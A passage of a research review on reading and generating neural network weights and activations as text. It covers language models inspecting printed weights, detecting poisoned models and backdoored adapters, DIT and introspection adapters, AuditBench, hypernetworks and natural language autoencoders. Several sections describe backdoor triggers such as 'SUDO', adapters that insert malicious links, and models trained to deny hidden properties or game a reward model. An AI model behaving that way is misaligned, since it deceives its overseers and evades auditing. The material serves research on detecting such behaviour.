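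In a different experiment, familiar examples strongly influenced Claude's answers. Kundu trained networks on four standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and padded them all to 8 inputs and 4 actions so that their shape wouldn't reveal the task. But the landing task, LunarLander, has that same shape, and Claude gave it as the answer in 26 of 28 attempts. When Kundu used 10 inputs and 5 actions instead, Claude wrongly named another benchmark with that shape in 21 of 28 attempts. In the other seven, it noticed the padding or the unused inputs and identified the task correctly, so the weights did contain enough information to identify it.

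Claude's answers about other networks followed a similar pattern. In all 15 runs on character-level models, it said the training language was English, even for the models trained on Python and Japanese. It had measured that the Python model seemed to use many more characters than the others, but it explained this away. It identified the image generators as models of handwritten digits in 11 of 21 runs, including every run on circles. Astra had done better on similar networks, so this isn't necessarily a limit on all language models.

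Claude was far better at finding mechanisms. In all 15 of the same runs on character-level models, it included the head that Kundu had measured as the strongest copier. It also picked the sycophantic Gemma from the weights in all 6 runs, a task Astra had failed. Claude had the model's vocabulary and embeddings, which Astra may not have had, so it could calculate which heads copy answer labels such as "A" or "3".

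The score of 6 out of 6 is less impressive than it looks, because there were only three pairs of models and Claude named the same head in both runs on each pair. If two runs on the same pair are likely to agree, three lucky guesses would be enough to get that score. Kundu had also trained the sycophantic models specifically to repeat the user's answer, often a single letter or digit, which may have made them easier to spot than a model that flatters people in ordinary conversation.

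### Vehicles with animal names

Ahmed distinguished what Claude reads from what it remembers by moving a network's outputs. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the printed weights, without the class names, of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Claude named the data set with 90% confidence and, when asked what each output stood for, got all ten right.

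Part of the evidence was in the last layer, where seven hidden units had weights of one sign to the four vehicle outputs and of the opposite sign to the six animal outputs. In the standard order, the vehicles are outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Ahmed then moved them to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. This doesn't change how the network processes a picture, and its accuracy stayed the same.

Claude found the group at its new positions but assigned the class names in the standard order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. For example, it called the automobile and truck outputs "deer" and "horse". A reader who had traced the outputs back to visual features could still have recognized them as vehicles. In a session on the unaltered network, Claude had written that "the weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which".

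Reordering the outputs is a more precise test than shuffling all the weights, because it preserves everything the network learned and removes only the familiar order. When Ahmed also tried shuffling, Claude's confidence fell to 45%, but it still guessed CIFAR-10 and didn't detect that the numbers had been scrambled. Because CIFAR-10 is so well known, naming it correctly is weak evidence that a model understood the weights.

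Ahmed had trained a network to sort satellite images into six types of land cover, with 99.57% accuracy. Claude was 70% confident that the images were photographs of animals. It had found a real feature that responds to green and favours output 4, but it concluded that output 4 meant "frog" when it actually meant "trees".

Claude's arithmetic was often excellent. For example, it correctly estimated that one network had stopped training after three steps. By default, the software keeps 90% of certain running averages at each step, so an average that starts at 1 and receives almost nothing new falls to $0.9^3 = 0.729$ after three steps, close to the printed values.

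Claude also identified when a network had been trained on grey images, although the prompt described the input as colour. If the red, green and blue inputs are identical, their weights receive identical updates, so the differences between those weights don't change during training. The software draws the initial weights between $-1/\sqrt{27}$ and $1/\sqrt{27}$, so no difference can exceed $2/\sqrt{27} \approx 0.385$, and none did. But two lightly trained networks for colour images also passed this test, so passing it doesn't prove that the images were grey.

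Ahmed ran most tests only once, and the question in the reordering test invited Claude to name a well-known data set. Claude also had no calculator, and following about 125,000 weights without one may be too much for any reader. Claude reported looking closely at the first and last layers and only sampling the middle. It might trace far more of the network if it could use code to do the calculations.

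### Looking for a poisoned model

Reading weights would be most useful to an auditor if it revealed bad behaviour that tests had missed. Goworek and colleagues trained language models with 190 million weights and poisoned some so that they would write gibberish whenever the word "SUDO" appeared in angle brackets. They gave Astra the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one as text and told it one was poisoned. Astra could search the files but not run code.

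In another test, Astra compared pairs of LoRA adapters, one harmless and one malicious. The harmless adapters made a model talk as if to a child or like a gloomy robot, and the malicious ones made it lie or run a scam. The hardest test used adapters with a backdoor that made the model insert malicious links or refuse to help.

| Altered model | Correct | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
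|---|---|---|
| Poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Poisoned by further training | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Malicious adapter | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, extra-high effort | 17 of 32 | 43% |

The figures in the last column are calculated as if the runs were independent, which makes the first and third results look more certain than they are. All ten runs in the first row compared the same two models. If Astra had always mistaken the same harmless difference for a sign of poisoning, it would have scored either 10 or 0, with perhaps an even chance of each. Similarly, the malicious and harmless adapters make only four different pairs.

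Astra's reasoning makes luck a less likely explanation for the first row. In every run, Astra found a few tokens reserved for special purposes that looked trained in the poisoned model and untrained in the clean one. This was probably a real trace of the attack, because ordinary text almost never contains these tokens, while the gibberish used tokens from the whole vocabulary. However, Astra mistook the reserved tokens for the trigger.

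Astra usually concluded, wrongly, that the model poisoned by further training had been taught to stop writing early. In these tests, Astra never found the trigger or described what a malicious adapter did. A much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, also managed the first task, with 23 correct answers out of 28, but not the second or third.

A real audit would be harder because an auditor seldom has a clean version of the suspect model for comparison or knows in advance that one of two models is poisoned, though being able to use code would make it easier. As a translation of the weights, "this one is poisoned" omits when the model misbehaves and what it does, which an auditor needs to know next.

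### Three repairs for one fault

Repairing a network by editing its weights may not show that a language model understands them. The best-known example is the repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Alibaba model that reasons in writing before it answers and often repeats itself until it runs out of space. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it scored 7.9%, and 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

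Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make the model better at mathematics without using gradients. They mentioned looping as a possible problem and let Astra use Python and up to 50 batches of practice problems. Astra edited 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, and the score rose to 48.1%.

Astra had written short texts with and without repetition and used them to find a direction $d$ in the residual stream that seemed to go with looping. It then subtracted this direction from the outgoing weights of 64 hidden units in each of two layers, 15 and 19. If hidden unit $j$ has activation $a_j$ and its outgoing weights change from $w_j$ to $w_j - c_j d$, the layer's output changes by

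$$\sum_j a_j(w_j - c_j d) - \sum_j a_j w_j = -\Big(\sum_j c_j a_j\Big)\,d.$$

So the edit pushes the residual stream along one fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activations. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, identifies this as a form of activation steering, which researchers already use to change a model's behaviour. Goedecke thinks a competent person would have tried much the same thing.

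Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same model and the same number of practice batches, and it found a different repair that raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1%. Claude changed only 6,144 weights, all in the part of the model that turns its final activation into a choice of token. It made "Wait", the word that filled most of the loops, less likely and the marker that ends the reasoning more likely. It also multiplied the final activations by 0.68, which shrinks the score $z_i$ of every token.

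Part of this is just a change of temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of the next token is. At temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. The benchmark used a temperature of 0.6, and

$$e^{0.68\,z_i/0.6} \approx e^{z_i/0.88},$$

so shrinking the scores has the same effect as raising the temperature to 0.88. It also strengthens the benchmark's penalty on words the model has already used, from 1.5 to about 2.2. Kundu tested this part of the edit alone and got 20.9%, which is 28% of the improvement. On a test of following instructions, it accounted for 30.0 of the 32.1 points gained.

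*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) describes a third repair, which used gradients to edit up to 139,750 weights in the first three layers. Most of the effect amounts to adding a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream in each layer. This raised the score to about 45.6%, while Astra's edit scored 52.1% in the same tests. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's gave 62.2%.

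The three edits change the beginning, middle and end of the same model, and all of them raise its score. The direction Astra found may help cause the loops, but the higher score doesn't establish this, because edits based on other ideas raise it just as much. Kundu found that every answer the original model finished was correct, so almost anything that gets it to finish will help. The unedited model scored 19.6% when Kundu ran it at a temperature of 1.0.

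Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that their edit helps by stopping loops and doesn't add mathematical ability. They tested this on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and Astra raised its score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Claude couldn't improve it either. Maier adds that Astra had one run at each budget, that its edit with 25 practice batches reached only 14.1%, and that the original comparison left out ways to stop the loops that take less compute.

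### Scores on a wider range of tasks

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, turned these scattered demonstrations into a benchmark of 42 tasks. They let models analyse weights with code but limit or forbid running the network, and they check for violations automatically. The score multiplies the gain $S^+$ on the task by several penalties:

$$S = S^+ \cdot e^{-2.23D}\,(1 - 0.1u)\left(1 - 0.1\,\frac{E}{E_{\max}}\right)$$

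Here $D$ is the damage to the network's other abilities, $u$ measures the size of the edit, and $E/E_{\max}$ is the share of the allowed test runs the model used. A 10% loss in other abilities lowers the score by about 20%, while the penalties for edit size and test runs lower it by at most 10% each.

| Tasks | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol | DeepSeek v4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
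| Reading weights | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Repairing networks | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Recognizing impossible repairs | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Writing networks | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Compressing networks | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The first three models are versions of Claude. GPT-6.1-sol attempted only the 9 of 13 repairs that don't involve reasoning loops. The scores are lower bounds because any run that the automatic check flagged counts as zero until a person reviews it.

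The reading tasks include naming a game, finding induction heads and using the change in a model's weights to work out what further training taught it. GPT-6.1-sol did very well on these. But Marasini and colleagues also asked models to distinguish a skill that a fault was blocking, as in Qwen, from a skill the network had never learned. The three Claude models did no better than guessing on this task, and the other two scored lower.

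## Models trained to describe weight changes or to generate weights from text

General-purpose language models read printed weights inconsistently and often rely on familiar examples, so several groups have trained models specifically for translation. Most of these models translate only the change that fine-tuning makes to a network's weights. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. If it turns the weights $W$ into $W + \Delta W$, the translator only has to describe $\Delta W$.

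The main advantage is that researchers know what caused the weight change. If they fine-tune a model on answers written by a basketball fan, "basketball" is a correct description of $\Delta W$. They can make thousands of such examples, which gets around the shortage of correct answers that Atkinson saw as an obstacle.

Fine-tuned copies of one model also start from the same weights, so a given weight plays much the same role in all of them. Separately trained networks don't, and iter.ca expects them to represent the same concept in very different ways. Their hidden units can also be in different orders, which makes their weights harder to interpret. Atkinson trained 60,000 image classifiers from scratch, each with about 400,000 weights and each recognizing one of 1,000 classes, then trained a model to identify each classifier's class from its weights. The correct class was among the model's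 top ten predictions 47% of the time. Adding copies of the classifiers with their hidden units reordered to the training data raised this to 86%.

### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning can change every weight, but it often works nearly as well with a much simpler change. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the original matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. In a rank-8 adapter, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as $W$. Training adjusts only these numbers. At rank 1, $A$ is a single row, and every row of the change $BA$ is a multiple of it. For example, if $B$ is the column (1, 2) and $A$ is the row (3, 1, 4), the rows of $BA$ are (3, 1, 4) and (6, 2, 8).

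As with the hidden units of a ReLU network, different values of the two factors can give the same result. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the product $BA$ unchanged, and so does replacing them with $BM$ and $M^{-1}A$ for any invertible matrix $M$. A translator should therefore give the same description for every pair of factors with the same product.

An adapter is small compared with the model it modifies, but it is still very long when written out as text. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) uses rank-8 adapters for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that change 252 matrices and contain 21.8 million numbers. Written in thousandths, at 2.63 tokens per number, one adapter would take 57 million tokens. Trained translators avoid writing the numbers out. Some run the fine-tuned model, and others feed the numbers directly into a language model's internal vectors.

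### Making a fine-tuned model describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). They made each training example as follows:

1. Choose a topic, such as the NBA.
2. Have a language model answer ordinary questions in the style of someone who loves that topic.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the base model, using a rank-1 adapter, to answer this way only after a trigger such as "Your SEP code is 432" and to answer normally otherwise.
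4. Pair the fine-tuned model with the question "What topic have you been trained on?" and the answer "the NBA".

They made 4,760 of these models and set 100 aside for testing. On the rest they trained a single rank-16 adapter $T$, the DIT adapter, which they added to each fine-tuned model $M_i$ in turn. The loss was the usual one for predicting text, where $q_i$ is the question and $y_i$ the right answer:

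$$\min_T\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_{M_i \oplus T}(y_i \mid q_i)$$

Here $\oplus$ means adding an adapter to a model. The verbalizer is the fine-tuned model plus the DIT adapter. It runs with the weight change as part of its computation, which is how the change affects the answer, and it never receives the weights as input.

On the 100 held-out topics, DIT scored 4.76 out of 5 for Qwen3-4B, as judged by another language model. Without the adapter, the fine-tuned models scored 1.21 on the same question, and a separate model that guessed the topic from their answers to 20 questions scored 1.38. When the 20-question method included the secret trigger, it did about as well as DIT, which didn't need the trigger. DIT also worked when the trigger was an invisible character that never appeared in the adapter's training.

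This is a strong result on a narrow task. Picking one topic out of 4,760 takes only about 12 bits of information, and every model in the data had the same kind of secret. Goel and colleagues then trained a second DIT adapter on models that had learned fictional news stories, and it recovered the stories' headlines with a score of 4.22. But each adapter had learned to recover only one kind of information. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models, hardly better than no adapter.

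DIT also failed to find triggers. An adapter trained to report the three-digit code instead of the topic got 0 out of 100 right for each of five base models. The researchers suspect that triggers are inherently harder to find. If a program prints "yes" only when the cryptographic hash of its input matches a stored value, anyone reading the code can see that it may print "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so is practically impossible.

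### Broader training and its limits

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, kept the method but used larger models and more varied training data. They built 682 fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B in eight categories, including models that have odd habits, contain backdoors or play harmful roles. They also added a second training stage that rewards accurate reports over false ones.

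Researchers tested the introspection adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that were deliberately given a known hidden property and had learned to deny it. An AI agent with access to the adapter identified the property in 59% of cases when allowed ten guesses per model, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The adapter alone described the property correctly at least some of the time in 50 of the 56 models.

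Accuracy in describing held-out behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 37.7% with a 0.6-billion-weight model to 77.3% with a 14-billion-weight one. The descriptions could still omit the main point. One test model had learned 52 habits as ways of getting higher scores from a reward model (the program that grades answers during training). The adapter's descriptions revealed 16 of these habits but never mentioned their purpose.

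False reports, or confabulations, are a more serious problem for an auditor because they look just like correct answers. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested introspection adapters on seven other planted behaviours. The adapters missed some of them entirely and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own adapter detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of false reports, but it also needs the model's fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

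One cause of these failures seems to be memorization. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that a DIT-style adapter can learn its training models nearly by heart within 300 steps. They made extra examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models and combining their descriptions:

$$\tilde\theta = \lambda\theta_i + (1-\lambda)\theta_j$$

This works because a blend of two models fine-tuned from the same base tends to show some of each model's behaviour. The method raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points. It takes almost no extra compute because it doesn't require fine-tuning another model.

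Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) set a harder task in *Imprint Reader*. Their translator had to state a specific fact or behaviour that a model had just learned, and the question gave no hint about the subject. As controls, they added empty and random weight changes to the training data, for which the right answer was that the model had learned nothing. On new weight changes, at least one of 100 attempts was correct for 16% of the behaviours and 2% of the facts. The facts that the translator missed were in the weights, because the researchers had kept only facts that the model could answer questions about after fine-tuning but not before. An auditor who does not know what kind of secret to look for could probably expect results closer to these low scores than to DIT's 4.76.

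### Reading the numbers without running the network

A fine-tuned model that describes itself may conceal things, and the change in its weights can interfere with the adapter meant to report that change. *LoRAcles* avoids these problems by giving the weights of the fine-tuning adapter to a separate language model. According to the *LoRAcle* model card, the method compresses the weight change into a series of directions and inserts them into the separate model's residual stream at positions normally used for tokens.

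The training data is also easier to produce. The researchers fine-tune adapters on small sets of ordinary documents, then train the translator to answer questions about those documents. In one example from the *LoRAcles* data, the documents give advice on managing asthma, and the translator must say what the model was trained to know or do. Because nobody has to invent a behaviour and plant it, the researchers could use up to 100,000 adapters, and performance improved smoothly as they added more. The translator had some success at describing triggers that depend on the meaning of a prompt, which no earlier tool had managed. However, its answers still contain fabrications and cover only the most noticeable changes.

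Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, studied whole but very small networks. Each is a one-layer transformer with about 2,000 weights, excluding embeddings, that sorts four-token inputs into ten classes. A small learned layer turns each row of a weight matrix into one input for a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, and a label marks which matrix the row came from.

The researchers first tested whether the language model could use these weights at all, by training it to simulate the tiny networks. The training had four stages:

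1. Given a random matrix $W$ and a list $h$, find the largest entry of $Wh$.
2. Compute all the entries of $Wh$.
3. Do the same for the matrices of an attention layer.
4. Do it for real trained networks, with new ones arriving at every step so that memorizing them is useless.

In the first stage, accuracy stayed at 10% for about 2,000 steps and then jumped to 92%. But when the researchers asked for a complete hidden layer in one go, which computes $h$ plus a correction that depends on the weights, accuracy plateaued at 45%, the same as a classifier that ignored the weights and used only $h$. They solved this by having the language model do only the multiplications, in five runs for each run of the tiny network, while ordinary code added the results, applied the nonlinear functions and passed everything on. Together, the model and code predicted the outputs of unseen networks with 99% accuracy.

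That figure is easy to misread, because the model only had to multiply a matrix by a list, which takes one line of code, and code did everything else. The experiment shows that a language model can learn to take raw weights as input and calculate with them, but it outputs a number rather than an explanation.

For the second part, the model learned to answer 17 fixed questions, such as "Does this model have dead neurons in its MLP?", about networks with harmless faults. Kabra and colleagues then combined its answers into a suspicion score and tested the score on networks with backdoors, which were absent from the training data. It ranked a backdoored network above a clean one 93% of the time for the standard backdoor and 81% for a mixture of four kinds, compared with 50% for guessing.

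In the mixed test, a simple formula based on the size and structure of two weight matrices did slightly better than the language model on the standard backdoor (93% against 89%). But the formula did worse than guessing on a much fainter backdoor, where the language model scored 77%, so the language model is less affected by a change of method. At the setting that catches 94% of the standard backdoors, however, it would also wrongly flag 20% of clean networks, and its answers don't include the trigger or what the backdoor does. Starting from the model that had learned to simulate networks lowered the mixed result to 73%, so being able to calculate a network's output evidently doesn't help much in identifying what is odd about it.

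### Generating weights from text

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs another network's weights, and one that takes text as input can serve as a reconstructor. It can be trained with either of two losses. One measures how far the generated weights are from those of an existing adapter trained for the same task. The other measures how well the model performs with the generated adapter loaded, which avoids averaging over equivalent weights.

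Sakana AI's *Text-to-LoRA* takes a short description of a task and produces an adapter for it in a single step. The company has used both losses. Its training data covered 479 language tasks, according to The Decoder's *new method adapts language models without training*. Doc-to-LoRA, from the same company, takes a whole document instead. As the blogger chanmuzi explains, it relies on context distillation, which trains the adapted model to answer without the document as the original model answers with it. For a document $d$, a question $x$ and a hypernetwork $D$, a loss of this kind is

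$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{W}(\cdot \mid d, x)\ \|\ p_{W + D(d)}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Tian, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Weight*, generate part of an image classifier from a list such as "a photo of a bird, a photo of a cat". The generated part has 16,384 weights and connects two networks that stay fixed. They use a diffusion model that produces weights instead of pictures. During training, they add noise $\epsilon$ to real weights $\theta_0$, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy weights $\theta_n$, the step number $n$ and the text $v$:

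$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\phi(\theta_n, n, v) \big\rVert^2$$

One extra term in the loss trains the model to treat networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units as equivalent. Another penalizes generated weights that a second network can distinguish from real ones.

*Program-as-Weights* (2026) describes a system that resembles a compiler. A model with 4 billion weights takes a specification, such as "Classify if a message needs immediate attention or can wait", and generates an adapter for a 0.6-billion-weight model that runs on a laptop. The compiler was trained on 10 million examples.

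| System | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-LoRA | Matches the performance of existing adapters | Adapters trained separately for each task |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Near-perfect retrieval from documents over four times the context window | The base model can't take in such documents at once |
| Text2Weight | 73.6% accuracy on unseen tasks | 64.0% for one universal model |
| Program-as-Weights | Matches a prompted 32-billion-weight model | About 50 times the memory |

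These systems produce working weights, but it is less clear how much of those weights is reconstructed from the text, because the hypernetwork and the base model already contain a great deal of information. For example, the description "Translate from Gujarati to Marathi" is enough to produce a translator only if the base model already has some ability in both languages.

In Text2Weight, each task is a random choice of 8 to 32 classes from a standard image collection, and an "unseen" task is a new combination of classes from the same collection. Accuracy was slightly higher on unseen tasks than on seen ones (73.6% against 72.9%), which suggests that the new combinations added little difficulty. A class from outside the collection would be a better test.

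### How close anyone has come to a round trip

Han and colleagues treat reading weights and generating them as separate branches of research, and so far they mostly are. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which one program describes a weight change, another generates a new change from that description alone, and the researchers compare the two changes.

Translating text into weights and back is easier than starting from weights. *Parametric Skills* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that turns skill documents, which are written instructions for a type of task, into adapters. In the first of three training stages, the adapted model has to reproduce the document's text. Success at this shows that the adapter preserves the document's content. But the hypernetwork could store documents in a convenient form that ordinary fine-tuning would never produce, so the result doesn't show that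 anyone can translate ordinary fine-tuned adapters into text.

Swadha and colleagues tested this difference. They also started from skill documents, and trained a writer that works like a DIT adapter but outputs a whole document. On adapters from a hypernetwork, the writer recovered 39% to 44% of a document's key instructions. When given an adapter for a different skill, it recovered only 1.3% to 1.5%, so the text did come from the adapter.

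Methods that used only the weight values did much worse. One such method picked the right document out of 237 candidates for all 37 test skills, but a learned map from weights to text conveyed only about one bit of information from a 1,000-token document. The map scored about the same when given the wrong adapter, so the documents it produced looked reasonable but were generic.

The researchers then compared two kinds of adapter for 41 other skills. They trained the reciting kind to print its document word for word. The behavioural kind learned only to answer requests as if it had the document, so the text itself was never a training target. The writer recovered 90% to 93% of the instructions from reciting adapters of rank 64, but only 1% to 2% from behavioural ones. To see what the recovered documents were worth, the researchers put them in the base model's prompt and gave it 323 tasks:

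| What the base model had | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 55.5% |
| Original document | 77.0% |
| Document recovered from a reciting adapter | 73.8–75.1% |
| Document recovered from a behavioural adapter | 54.6–55.7% |
| The behavioural adapter itself, with no document | 65.6% |

The behavioural adapters raised the score by 10 points, so they had clearly learned something useful, but none of it appeared in the text. The writer had been trained only on adapters that store their documents, which partly explains the failure. But another writer, trained on 45 behavioural adapters in a smaller experiment, still recovered only about 7%. Most adapters in practical use are behavioural.

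For these, Swadha and colleagues used an AI agent that runs the model with and without the adapter, looks for differences and writes instructions. In ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores, the base model won 25% of games, and the adapter raised this to 81%. With the agent's instructions in its prompt instead, the base model won 58%. That is more than half of the adapter's gain, but the model also won 52% with instructions from an agent that had an adapter for a completely different task. With feedback on its drafts, an agent without any adapter did as well as one that had the right adapter, so a capable writer can produce useful instructions for this game without any information from the weights.

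Having the right adapter mattered when its behaviour was arbitrary. One adapter converted software commands into configuration files using its own conventions. Instructions written from this adapter produced exactly the right file 21% of the time, while those written from a wrong adapter never did. In another test, the researchers trained ALFWorld adapters to make one pointless move, such as typing "inventory" just before winning. The agent's instructions stated the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions. But the base model, given these instructions, won while following the rule in only 0.5% of games for one rule and 5.3% for the other, although the adapters followed their own rules in more than 80%. Here the text was correct but the reconstruction failed, because prompting a small model with instructions is a poor way to reproduce an adapter's behaviour.

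Chen and colleagues come near a joined system from another side, since their reader can also help to change weights. They write a description $b$ of the behaviour they want, such as refusing harmful requests, and calculate how a small weight change $\delta$ would affect the reader's probability of giving that description. With $R$ for the reader's weights and $m$ for the question, the gradient is

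$$\nabla_\delta\,\big[-\log p(b \mid m,\ R + \delta)\big]_{\delta = 0}.$$

The reader started as a copy of the original model, so the researchers could use the same gradient to choose which of the original's weights to alter. Removing 0.5% of the weights, chosen this way, raised the refusal rate from 57.9% to 64.1%, and using the opposite description lowered it to 55.4%. Both changes are small but in the direction described. However, the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves instead of using ones the reader had produced.

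### What a complete test would need

The verbalizer and the reconstructor would have to work with the same base model. A LoRA adapter for Qwen doesn't fit Llama because the matrices have different shapes, and a description like "answers more briefly than before" can't be interpreted without knowing how the base model answered.

The comparison should be between functions, not weights. One reasonable score, modelled on FVE, compares the probabilities that each model gives for the next token:

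$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{original}}\,\|\,p_{\text{rebuilt}})}{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{original}}\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})}$$

Here "original" is the fine-tuned model, and $x$ is a prompt. The score is 1 if the rebuilt model behaves identically to the original on the chosen prompts and 0 if it is no closer to the original than the base model is.

The choice of prompts would matter a great deal. Suppose a DIT adapter correctly outputs "the NBA" for a model that mentions basketball only after its trigger, and a hypernetwork builds a new model from those two words. The new model would probably mention basketball all the time. It could score well on prompts with the trigger, but on ordinary prompts it would be further from the original than the base model is. Only someone who tested both kinds of prompt would notice that the new model lacks the trigger, and DIT can't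 find the trigger.

The test would also need kinds of behaviour that were absent from both programs' training, because the topic and news adapters did so badly on each other's models. Some of those behaviours should be arbitrary, as the household experiments show. The researchers should also repeat the whole process with a wrong adapter to measure how much the two programs can get right by guessing.

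Training the two programs together, as researchers already do for activations, would remove the need for labelled examples but might encourage the programs to develop a private code. A partial shortcut is to translate the activations that the weight changes alter. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) could often tell what a model had been fine-tuned to do before the model had written any tokens. But a reconstructor that returns activations for particular prompts does not show which weights would produce them.

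## Autoencoders that pass activations through English text

Activations are in some ways easier to translate than weights, because each is only a few thousand numbers long and researchers can easily collect millions of them. However, none comes with a correct description.

Some researchers avoid this problem by training a model on questions whose answers they already know. Others train a verbalizer, which turns an activation into text, together with a reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation, and test how closely the result matches the original. The main system of this kind is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026.

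### Readers with no way back

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained a language model to answer questions about activations, much as others train models to answer questions about images. To know the correct answers for training, the researchers controlled what the activations contained. For example, they could tell the target model to act like a pirate, record its activations during a conversation, and then ask about the assistant's tone. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the data is easy to produce because another language model writes the instructions, questions and answers.

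Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used more varied training data. They added yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", and a task that needs no labels, which is to predict the tokens just before or after the ones whose activations the model receives. Their oracle takes in an activation $v$ by adding it to the residual stream $h$ of a placeholder token after the second layer:

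$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The formula first gives $v$ the same length as $h$. If $h$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v$ is (0, 20), the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9).

One test used planted-trait models whose outputs hint at a secret word but never include it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It often guessed wrong because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

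Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing scores 0. The largest single gain came from better questions. They also filtered out bad answers on a secret-word task by asking ten times and keeping only answers that came up at least eight times. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left about four in five cases without an answer.

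No step converts an oracle's answer back into an activation, so researchers can measure the oracle's accuracy only on questions they can already answer. The question can also hint at an answer. If an auditor asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle can give a plausible answer without using the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction.

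### Early attempts to get from text to activations

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to rebuild activations from text using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A language model can then label each entry from texts that activate it. EleutherAI gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B a text and an entry's label, and asked it whether the entry was active at the text's last token.

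The dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 9B had about 131,000 entries, of which about 50 were active at a time. Llama identified fewer than half of the active entries. It correctly rejected about 90% of the inactive ones but wrongly marked the other 10%, some 13,000 entries, as active. When the researchers gave it the active entries and had it predict how strongly each was active, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the true values. In preliminary tests, replacing the activations with ones simulated from the labels almost completely destroyed Gemma's performance.

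This was a hard test for the labels because they describe dictionary entries in general, not one particular activation, and because nobody had trained them to make reconstruction easier.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) the closest precedent for their reconstructor. *HyperSteer* uses a hypernetwork trained to turn a written instruction into a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Steering the model this way worked about as well as putting the instruction in the prompt. The reconstructor has a stricter task, because it has to return one particular activation rather than any vector that produces the right behaviour.

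### How an NLA makes the round trip

An NLA involves three copies of one language model. The target model stays fixed and supplies the activations, and the other two become the verbalizer and the reconstructor. In the version for Qwen2.5-7B, the round trip has four steps:

1. The target model processes a text. The researchers take its activation at one token after layer 20 of 28, a list of 3,584 numbers, and scale it to length 1.
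2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector in four or five snippets. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces that token's embedding.
3. The verbalizer writes a description one token at a time, as a language model normally does.
4. The reconstructor, which has only the first 20 layers, reads the description inside another fixed prompt. A learned formula, $\hat h = Au + b$, turns its activation $u$ at the last token into the reconstruction $\hat h$.

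The last step needs the formula because the reconstructor reads a description, while the target model read the original text. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the two kinds of activation lie in different regions of the same space, and that the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ map one region to the other.

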